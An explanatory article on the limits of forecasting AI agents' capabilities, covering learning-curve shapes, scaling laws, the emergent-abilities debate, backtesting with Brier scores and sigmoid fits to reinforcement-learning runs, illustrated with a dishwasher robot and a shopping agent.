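# Limits of forecasting what AI agents will be able to do in social and physical settings

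## What it means to forecast an agent's capabilities

Capability forecasting means estimating what an AI system will be able to do before it is finished, or before anyone has tried it in the setting where it will work. Developers use these estimates to decide whether a training run is worth its cost. Governments and safety researchers use them to judge how much warning they will get before a system can do something dangerous. Researchers developed many of the methods for systems that classify images or predict text, which can be tested on a fixed list of items that a computer scores in minutes. Agents are harder to forecast because their actions change the situations they face next. Forecasting becomes more difficult when agents interact with people or act through a physical body.

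### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a system that observes an environment, acts in it and receives the consequences. One example is a household robot that has to load the dishwasher in a home it has never seen. The plates, the rack and the height of the counter differ from one home to the next. Another example is a shopping agent whose owner asks for a used bicycle under 600 dollars. It bargains with sellers, some of them people and some of them other agents.

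Researchers already test tasks close to both. *π0.5* (2025) tested robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data and reported success at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Loading a dishwasher is more demanding, since each item needs its own slot. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), large language models, which are systems trained to produce text, haggled over the prices of real consumer products, one as buyer and one as seller, with no people taking part. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites evidence of systematic biases in what shopping agents buy.

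The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop as follows: the agent keeps an internal state, the policy turns that state into an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. A reward function R gives a number for each action a in each state s. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of these numbers:

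V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

The expectation E averages over possible outcomes, given both the policy and the environment. The same robot policy can therefore have a high value in one kitchen and a low value in another, so a forecast of the robot's capabilities is incomplete if it doesn't specify the kitchens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by using reward to strengthen or weaken its actions. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce actions that someone has demonstrated. Imitation appeals to roboticists partly because RL needs exploration, which can be costly or unsafe on a real machine, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, notes that imitation also spares the developer from designing a reward. The two methods can be combined. *LeRobot* reports that RL with prior data,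 learned reward classifiers and human interventions can reach near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of real-world training.

A policy trained by imitation can copy demonstrations very accurately and still fail when it acts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy's own actions lead to. If a robot nudges a glass a centimetre out of place, and no demonstrator ever did that, the robot has no example for what it sees next. Forecasters may therefore be unable to predict success from imitation error, even when that error falls smoothly.

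An agent can also improve after training. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) separates feedback that changes the policy from feedback that only informs the next decision. A deployed agent can use the second kind without changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, by keeping notes, files and a record of what failed. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures this kind of improvement. On 17 tasks, the group compared two ways of using twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. One continuous run scored 43.0 points out of 100, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch, scored 36.1. The difference suggests that the agent benefited from its experience and not just from having more chances to succeed. A forecast for the shopping agent should therefore state whether it covers the agent on its first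 day or after a month with the same sellers.

### Three forecasts that people confuse

Forecasters extend curves along three different axes. All three curves tend to rise, which is probably why people mix them up.

A within-run forecast uses a partly finished training run to estimate how capable the agent will be when the run ends. For example, it might estimate how often a robot that has practised for 200 hours will succeed after 400. The training recipe (algorithm, settings, data mixture and base model) stays the same throughout.

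An across-run forecast uses finished training runs to predict the result of a larger one. For example, a developer who has trained policies on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 demonstrations may want to know how much better a policy would perform with 100,000 demonstrations or a larger model. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such runs. It helps only if the larger run resembles the smaller ones in everything except size.

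A calendar forecast plots the capabilities of the best available systems against their release dates and extends the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by placing many models on a common capability scale. Its trend reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028, a gain of 1.8 over three years, or twice the gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5. The release date is a proxy for the money, chips, data and ideas that drive progress, and the mix of these changes from one system to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computation behind frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that growth slowed, there would be much less reason to expect the trend to continue. The Rosetta Stone paper notes this risk and the opposite one, that progress could outpace the trend if AI systems speed up AI research.

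The term "learning curve" is ambiguous. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that it can refer to a plot against examples, iterations of an algorithm or resources, and that a claim about the curve's shape is meaningless unless the axis is specified. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve the term for plots against training-set size and use "training curve" for plots against iterations. In work on agents, "learning curve" usually means performance against experience or compute within one run.

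EdgeBench reports improvement over two time scales that are easy to confuse: hours of work on a task and model release dates. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the points that leading models gained in their first two hours on 18 tasks rose about eightfold, and its fitted trend doubles roughly every three months. This trend compares different models. It doesn't show that one agent left at work for three months will learn twice as fast, though "learning speed doubles every three months" could easily be read that way.

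### Capability, behaviour and economic effect

On any of these axes, the forecast is about capability, meaning what an agent can achieve on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "tried" matters because what a system can do is different from what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses "propensity" for the tendency.

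Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success rises steadily with ability θ and falls with difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and a sets how steep it is. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. The propensity model therefore multiplies two such functions, so that success is likely inside a band and drops off on either side. For example, suppose a system that likes red has to choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds 100 dollars and a blue one holds 101, even a slight preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference does. In tests on six families of language models, capability and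 propensity together predicted performance better than either alone. The questions were deliberately easy, to limit the effect of ability, so the gain may not be the same size on hard tasks.

The shopping agent may be able to get 10% off and still give in at the first counter-offer because training made it agreeable. An accurate forecast of its capabilities could therefore mislead its owner about how it will negotiate.

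An agent's economic effect depends on more than its capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, extrapolates the trend in time horizons to estimate when they would reach a working day, a week, a month and a year, but describes those dates as "not a forecast of product replacement". A robot that loads 95% of dishes correctly might still not sell if it costs too much or breaks the other 5%.

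### Three curve shapes

Viering and Loog list more than a dozen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. Three shapes are enough for most forecasts of agents' capabilities.

**Power law.** Error falls with the amount of data n as

error = c + k·n^(−b)

where c is the error that no amount of data removes. Set c to zero and b to 0.5, and suppose the robot fails on 40% of items after 1,000 demonstrations. It then fails on 20% after 4,000, 10% after 16,000 and 5% after 64,000. Each halving takes four times the data. The exponent makes an enormous difference: Viering and Loog report values of b between 0.07 and 0.35 from a large study of translation, language, image and speech models. At 0.35, halving the error takes about seven times the data; at 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times. And if c is 3%, success has a ceiling of 97%.

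If an agent's score follows a straight line in the logarithm of the input, each tenfold increase in the input adds the same number of points. For example, a shopping agent might get a good deal in 20% of test negotiations after 1,000 practice rounds, 35% after 10,000 and 50% after 100,000. If that trend continued, its success rate would reach 95% at 100 million rounds and 110% at a billion, which is impossible. Viering and Loog distrust the logarithm because it must eventually fail on any bounded score.

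**Sigmoid.** An S-shaped curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. EdgeBench uses the form

score = C / (1 + (m/t)^b)

where t is time, C the ceiling, m the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and b the steepness. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and b equal to 1, the score is 12 after half an hour, 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 53 after sixteen.

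The scores at one, two and four hours are 20, 30 and 40. A straight line in the logarithm of time, rising ten points per doubling, passes through all three exactly. Estimating the score at three hours is interpolation, because three hours is inside the observed range. The choice of curve barely matters there, since the line gives 35.8 and the sigmoid gives 36.0. Estimating the score at 32 hours is extrapolation, and the line gives 70 while the sigmoid gives 56. A forecaster can't tell from the three observations which curve is right, and choosing the wrong one would produce an error of 14 points.

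More data can help distinguish the sigmoid from the logarithmic line. Across EdgeBench's 134 tasks, the sigmoid's typical error was 0.39 points, against 0.72 for the logarithmic line. Three other S-shaped curves had errors of about 0.40, so the evidence favours an S-shape but does little to identify which one. A fit to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the average score up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point for all five models tested. That is impressive, but the forecast covers less than one doubling of time and applies to averages over many digital tasks. Single tasks showed long plateaus, sudden jumps and some regressions, which matters to anyone who needs a forecast for one task, such as loading a dishwasher.

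No shape wins everywhere. The power law with a floor does well in many of the studies that Viering and Loog review, yet in one comparison on 121 datasets an exponential curve gave the best fit 64 times and the power law 13 times. (That comparison looked only at points already observed, so it is weak evidence about extrapolation.)

Novikov offers a reason for the variety. In his simplest model, a learner masters a situation after meeting it once, and its error is the chance that the next situation is new. With 100 equally common situations, error falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 trials and 5% after 300. With a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones, as kitchens presumably have, error follows a power law. Novikov acknowledges that the model ignores generalisation, so learning to handle one oddly shaped bowl doesn't help with the next. His broader warning, which doesn't depend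 on this simplification, is that several mechanisms produce the same curve, so a forecaster can't tell from a good fit why the curve has its shape or when it will stop.

### What people and bodies add

Novikov's account of learning curves requires constant conditions and an unchanging goal. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a score changed because the learner changed or because the world did. A fixed test meets that requirement fairly well, but kitchens and markets mostly don't.

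The most obvious problem in a market is that counterparts react to the agent's behavior. If sellers notice that the shopping agent always offers to split the difference, they can open with a higher price. The agent then gets worse deals even though its policy hasn't changed.

Physical trials also take real time. If one load takes ten minutes, 10,000 loads keep a single robot busy for 69 days nonstop. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* lists related problems: trial and error wears out devices, collisions are hard to undo, and laboratories own few robots to run in parallel. Software agents can also make mistakes that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Wear is a particular problem for forecasting because the gripper changes over the 10,000 trials, so the early and late points on the curve come from slightly different hardware. Simulation supplies many more trials, but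 under conditions that differ slightly from real ones, and *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) describes transferring skills from simulation to real environments as an unsolved challenge.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as success, which can be hard to judge: a bowl can sit neatly in the rack and still be dirty, and a cheap bicycle can turn out to have a cracked frame. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists five constraints that set physical work apart from computer work: unverifiable outcomes, partial observation, limited simulation, irreversible actions and the need to keep pace with events. Of the 64 benchmarks it examines, only three explicitly test whether an agent can judge the outcome of its own action. Difficulty is also hard to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that human working time may not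 be the best measure for physical tasks. That seems right, because the two seconds a person takes to set a wine glass in a rack are a poor guide to how hard the task is for a robot.

Conditions change after a forecast is made. A household buys new plates, a marketplace rewrites its refund rules, and more sellers start using their own agents. Some settings also keep producing tasks that nobody anticipated.

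## Stating a forecast so that it can be tested

Forecasters need to state which conditions a forecast applies to before publishing it, because kitchens and markets keep changing afterward. The forecast "Robots will soon load dishwashers" is so vague that almost any result could count for or against it.

### What to fix in advance

Wang, Wang and Deng assembled 287 forecasting questions about world events for *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). Each question pairs a yes-or-no statement with a rule naming the source that will settle it. One question, posed as of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it.

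A forecast about an agent needs more detail because the result also depends on the test setup. The table lists eight details to specify, with invented figures for the two running examples.

| What to fix | Dishwasher robot | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and recipe | One named two-armed robot, imitation learning, today's base model and settings | One named language model with no further training |
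| Tools and effort | No human help, one attempt, 15 minutes per load | Browser, notes file and payment card; at most 50 messages per seller |
| Environment | 20 homes absent from the training data, ten of the household's own items per load | Used-bicycle listings on one named marketplace in one city |
| Counterparts | Residents stay out of the kitchen | Human sellers who have never dealt with the agent |
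| Measure | All ten items in a slot and none broken, according to an independent inspector | A bicycle for under 600 dollars and at least 10% below the asking price, which a mechanic finds roadworthy |
| Threshold | At least 160 of 200 loads | At least 60 of 100 attempts |
| Date or resource level | After training on 100,000 demonstrations | March 2027 |
| Probability | 30% | 55% |

It is easy to leave tools and effort out of a forecast, but they can change the result a lot. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. With three simple tools and a cap of 50 messages and two million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), it solved about 33%. The best public set-up using the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for a simple set-up and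 87% for a carefully tuned one. They expected agents to reach 90% in March 2026 with the tuned set-up and in January 2028 with the simple one. If they hadn't specified the effort, a score of 70% could have been read as either above or below the forecast.

The robot forecast also has a condition that may never come true. If nobody trains the policy on 100,000 demonstrations, the forecast is void rather than wrong, whereas the shopping forecast comes due in March 2027 whatever happens. (The 200 loads and 100 purchases are placeholders, since the number of trials needed depends on the reliability that the forecaster wants to establish.)

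### How the measure shapes the curve

The same progress by an agent can look different depending on how it is measured. Suppose the robot handles each of ten items correctly with probability p, and a mistake with one item doesn't affect the others. The chance of a complete load is then p¹⁰. A robot that gets each item right 80% of the time completes about 11% of its loads. At 90% per item it completes 35%, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Over the same range, the average number of items handled correctly rises from 8 to 9.9 per load. The robot therefore seems decent from the start if we count items, but goes from nearly useless to reliable if we count complete loads.

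Real mistakes probably cluster, which makes the calculation wrong. If poor lighting made the robot fail on every item in one kitchen out of ten, and it never failed elsewhere, its success rate would be 90% per item and also 90% per load. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate per item can't tell whether the robot will finish 35% of its loads or 90%, so testers should record which items failed together.

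### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language model researchers have argued about the same effect for years. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

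The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design, by scaling it to 540 billion parameters. A forecaster would have been wrong to expect no progress from scale, whether they extrapolated GPT-3's flat trend or relied on its developers' diagnosis.

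Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the answers. They start from a model's loss per token, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the chance of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

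where c and α are constants and α is negative. If the marker accepts only a completely correct answer of L tokens, the chance of success is roughly p^L. For illustration, suppose the loss starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in size, and the answer is ten tokens long.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
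| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The count of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the column for complete answers seems to jump at around 10 billion parameters. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 20 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would score zero about 70% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

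Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on real models. When they re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict measure. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. For one model family, they switched to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no answer is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

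Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Part of the BIG-Bench analysis relies on a formula for detecting jumps, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet its threshold for a jump. This objection doesn't apply to the 92% figure, which comes from hand-labelled cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps under the Brier score as well. On two multiple-choice tests, performance rose sharply once the loss from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, fell below a certain level. The two results concern different models and tests, so both could be right. Partial credit seems to smooth out many jumps, but not all.

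Users usually need the whole task done. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 is unhelpful. The owner of the dishwasher would presumably also object to one smashed plate, even if the other nine were clean. Wei accepted that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His 2022 paper had already reported that loss improved on six tasks while the scores stayed flat, and this hadn't helped predict when the scores would rise.

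The two sides are compatible on most points. The disagreement that matters for forecasting is whether anyone can use the smooth measure to predict a change in the strict one before it happens. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete whose jump height rises gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A coach who knows the hurdle's height can predict roughly when that will happen. But the post argues that for many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, nobody knows how to break the task into predictable parts until someone has solved it.

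The robot is the easier case by that standard, since a load consists of items that a tester can measure individually. The steps of a successful negotiation are much less clear. A good opening offer may be worthless if the agent's next message annoys the seller, and many things could annoy a seller.

### How often tasks follow a fitted law

Tasks with irregular trends can be too common for forecasters to treat as exceptions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, followed no visible trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

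The same task could also change category between experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one research group's data but followed a clean law in another's. The groups used different model designs and task formats, including different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one data set because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. So part of the irregularity comes from how people run experiments, and the paper notes that better techniques may reduce it. The tasks are also short language tests, so 39% is a poor estimate for tasks in kitchens or markets. It is still a good reason not to assume that a new task will follow a law without checking.

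In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the trouble to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to the pre-training loss of tiny models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested the predictions on larger ones. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. These results apply only to loss. For performance on tasks, the paper's review of earlier work concludes that well-chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity.

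Even the laws for loss predicted well only over about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, fits to separate samples of training runs gave increasingly different predictions, because each sample implied a different floor for the loss, and the floor dominates the prediction far from the data. In a comparison of two language model designs, one was better at every size near the data. The other appeared to overtake it at untested sizes, but only when the researchers let each curve have its own floor instead of assuming a common one. They couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right.

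### Backtesting

A backtest measures how well a forecasting method would have done in the past if it had used only the data available at the time. In the earlier example, a logarithmic line and a sigmoid fitted an agent's scores over the first four hours equally well. Suppose the developer has since let the agent run for 64 hours and wants to know which curve to trust.

The developer first hides every score after hour four and fits both curves to the remaining scores. Extended to hour 16, the line gives 60 points and the sigmoid 53. To turn these forecasts into probabilities, the developer needs a question, such as whether the score will reach 57, and an estimate of the usual error. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the line implies a 73% chance and the sigmoid 23%.

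Now the developer looks up the hidden score. It's 54, so the answer is no. The Brier score works for forecasts just as it does for a model's answers:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The line scores 0.73² = 0.53 and the sigmoid 0.23² = 0.05. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

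One question is weak evidence, so the developer moves the cut-off to hour eight, refits both curves, asks about hour 32, and then repeats the procedure from hour 16. Suppose the line gives the event an 80% chance in the second round and 60% in the third, the sigmoid gives 40% and 20%, and the event happens only in the second. Over all three rounds, the line's average score is 0.31 and the sigmoid's is 0.15. The line has done worse than forecasting 50% every time, although it lost to the sigmoid in only two of the three rounds. Pimpale and colleagues used a similar moving cut-off, based on release dates instead of hours, to compare six ways of forecasting language models.

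The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound confident worsens it to 0.25, and reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30. On the hard questions about world events that Wang and colleagues used, the best agent they tested scored roughly 0.17, only about 31% below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

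Later information can slip into a backtest unnoticed. Wang and colleagues note that an old web address may now show updated text, and that a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened afterwards. Their filter withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages. A filter cannot remove what a language model may have learned about the outcome in training, so the researchers posed their questions after the models' training data ended. With capability curves, the forecaster's own memory is also a problem, because anyone who knows that a benchmark levelled off last year will be tempted to include a sigmoid among the candidates.

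A backtest also supports only the kind of extrapolation it tested. The example tests forecasts that reach four times as far as the data, so it offers much less reassurance about a forecast that reaches a hundred times as far.

### Bends beyond the data

Backtests and good fits share a weakness: neither can reveal a change that has left no trace in the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that makes the problem easy to see. It joins several power laws with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, it reads

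y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error, x is the amount of data or compute, a is the floor and b sets the overall level. The exponent c₀ sets how fast the error falls before the break, d is where the break occurs, c₁ is the change in the exponent there, and f sets how gradual the break is. When x is far below d, the long bracket is almost exactly 1 and an ordinary power law remains, but when x is far above d, the error falls with exponent c₀ + c₁.

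Suppose the robot fails on 50% of items after 1,000 demonstrations, with a floor of zero and c₀ equal to 0.1, and a sharp break occurs at 10,000 demonstrations, with c₁ at 0.5 and f at 0.1. At 5,000 demonstrations the error is 43%, and the break has changed it by only about 0.005% of its value, far too little for any robot experiment to detect. A forecaster who extends the power law to 100,000 demonstrations predicts an error of 32%, but the true figure is 10%. If c₁ were negative, the error would instead be higher than predicted, because progress would slow down or reverse. Gradual breaks are easier to detect early. If f were 1, the error at 5,000 demonstrations would already be nearly a fifth lower than the simple power law implies.

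The formula gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks in one benchmark, and no rival formula came first on more than 14% of either. In most of these tests, though, the data used for fitting included the region around a break. Caballero and colleagues also acknowledge that, with enough segments, their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit alone is weak evidence that its forecasts will be accurate.

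In their experiment with four-digit addition, a small model's progress bent sharply at about 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend. Each point averaged more than 1,000 training runs, which kept noise low by the standards of the field but would be impractical for a household robot.

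Adding more segments can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises methods that return a single best curve, including broken scaling laws, because such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A forecaster with only the first 5,000 demonstrations should therefore spread probability over several outcomes, including the 32% error, the 10% error and a plateau. The probability given to each should depend on how often the curves for similar tasks have bent in the past, which a backtest across many tasks can estimate.

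## Extending the learning curve of a training run

Forecasts within a single training run are the easiest to check, because every score comes from the same agent and the developer learns the answer when the run ends. RL for language models has also become expensive enough that such forecasts are valuable.

### A sigmoid for RL

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to test whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. Most of their runs trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

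The researchers measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had set aside at random from the training collection. They described its growth with compute C by a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is EdgeBench's curve for an agent's hours of work, with a starting score added and training compute in place of time. R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its gain from R₀ to A, and B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and nine times as much if B is 2.

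The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because scores early in training often depart from the later trend. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74 and the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. A larger model's scores also followed their forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

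This test was easier than the size of the run suggests. The fitted values (B of 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours) imply that the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. A forecaster who assumed no progress after 50,000 would have been wrong by at most three percentage points. The result is therefore good evidence that a sigmoid can locate a plateau once the run is close to it, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have located it after 5,000 GPU-hours, when the run had made about a fifth of its gain.

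The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used few problems per update, the held-out score kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stalled early, so a forecast of the held-out score would have predicted the benchmark scores poorly.

### Why an early leader can finish behind

A change that raises a run's ceiling can also slow the run down. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but C_mid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. If both runs started at an illustrative pass rate of 0.30, then at 5,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit would have reached 0.54 and the other 0.36. The fitted curves would cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A developer who planned to train for 100,000 GPU-hours but compared the recipes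 at 5,000 would therefore choose the worse one.

Small technical details can also change the ceiling. RL systems for language models often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so the mismatch distorts what the model learns. When Khatri and colleagues used a more precise number format for the model's final layer in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

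Nine points is a large gain for a change in number format, but the two ceilings are extrapolations from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours. The gain also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed the fix from their finished recipe, the eight-billion-parameter model did about as well, but a larger model did worse. A forecaster therefore can't add a gain measured in one recipe to the ceiling of another. If a developer corrects a fault like this halfway through a run, the scores from before and after belong to different curves.

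Some runs break down before they reach a ceiling. In these experiments, trouble usually began when the length limit cut off 10–15% of the model's answers, after which performance got worse and didn't recover without intervention. A recipe modelled on the one that the Chinese company DeepSeek published became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues reasonably claim predictability only for stable recipes, but their sigmoid can only rise, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance of a breakdown separately.

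### When two curves fit the same scores

Suppose, for illustration, that a run follows a sigmoid with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. A forecaster sees the scores between 2,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours and draws a log-linear line through the first and last.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| 8,000 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
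| 16,000 | 0.576 | 0.595 |
| 100,000 | 0.604 | 0.717 |

At 100,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid predicts a pass rate of 0.60 and the line predicts 0.72. If the developer needs 0.70, that budget is enough if the line is right, but no budget will be enough if the sigmoid is right. Doubling the run to 16,000 GPU-hours would barely help to choose between the two fits, because they differ there by only about 0.02. Khatri and colleagues treat a difference of that size between two fitted ceilings as possibly due to chance.

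Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice with real scores in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open language model from Alibaba, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the scores up to training step 200, then continued each run to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

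Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. On every benchmark, the shares of the variation in scores that they accounted for differed by less than four percentage points. The sigmoid fit better in seven of ten comparisons, but it has one more adjustable parameter.

After step 200 the line and the sigmoid diverged, and which one forecast better depended on the training mixture. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line. The run that included coding problems levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores and the sigmoid did better on most benchmarks. With only one run per mixture, chance may explain part of this difference. Mathematics scores stayed close to the forecasts in both runs, but forecasts of coding and planning were less reliable. Scores on single benchmarks were also more erratic than their average.

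Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the curves are so hard to tell apart. In their model, RL mainly changes how often the system chooses each of its problem-solving strategies. Training raises the probability of the strategies that work, and both a sigmoid and a log-linear line approximate this growth over a short stretch of training. The derivation is highly idealised, since it assumes a single training problem and treats the skill of carrying out a strategy as fixed.

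The fitted ceilings were even less certain than the choice of curve. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model already scored 36.7% at step 200, so the same scores imply a further gain of about 12 points under the first measure and little more than one under the second. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which suggests that the scores had not yet begun to level off.

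A model can also get worse at skills that agents need while its score on the training task rises. One of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used requires a model to send a correctly formatted request to another program. Qwen's score on this test fell from 30.9% to 22.7% after mathematics training. In one example, the original model correctly requested five facts about axolotls. The trained model sent the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, improved from 43.3% to 52.6%. The developer of a shopping agent would need a separate curve for tool use, and couldn't safely assume that it would rise or fall as another model's did.

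### Rewards that rise unevenly

The pass rate on mathematics problems rises fairly smoothly as a model's skill improves, but rewards in interactive tasks often don't. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a video game in which the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten more for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but little more to score 15 or 20, so the learning curve is uneven even if the agent's skill improves steadily.

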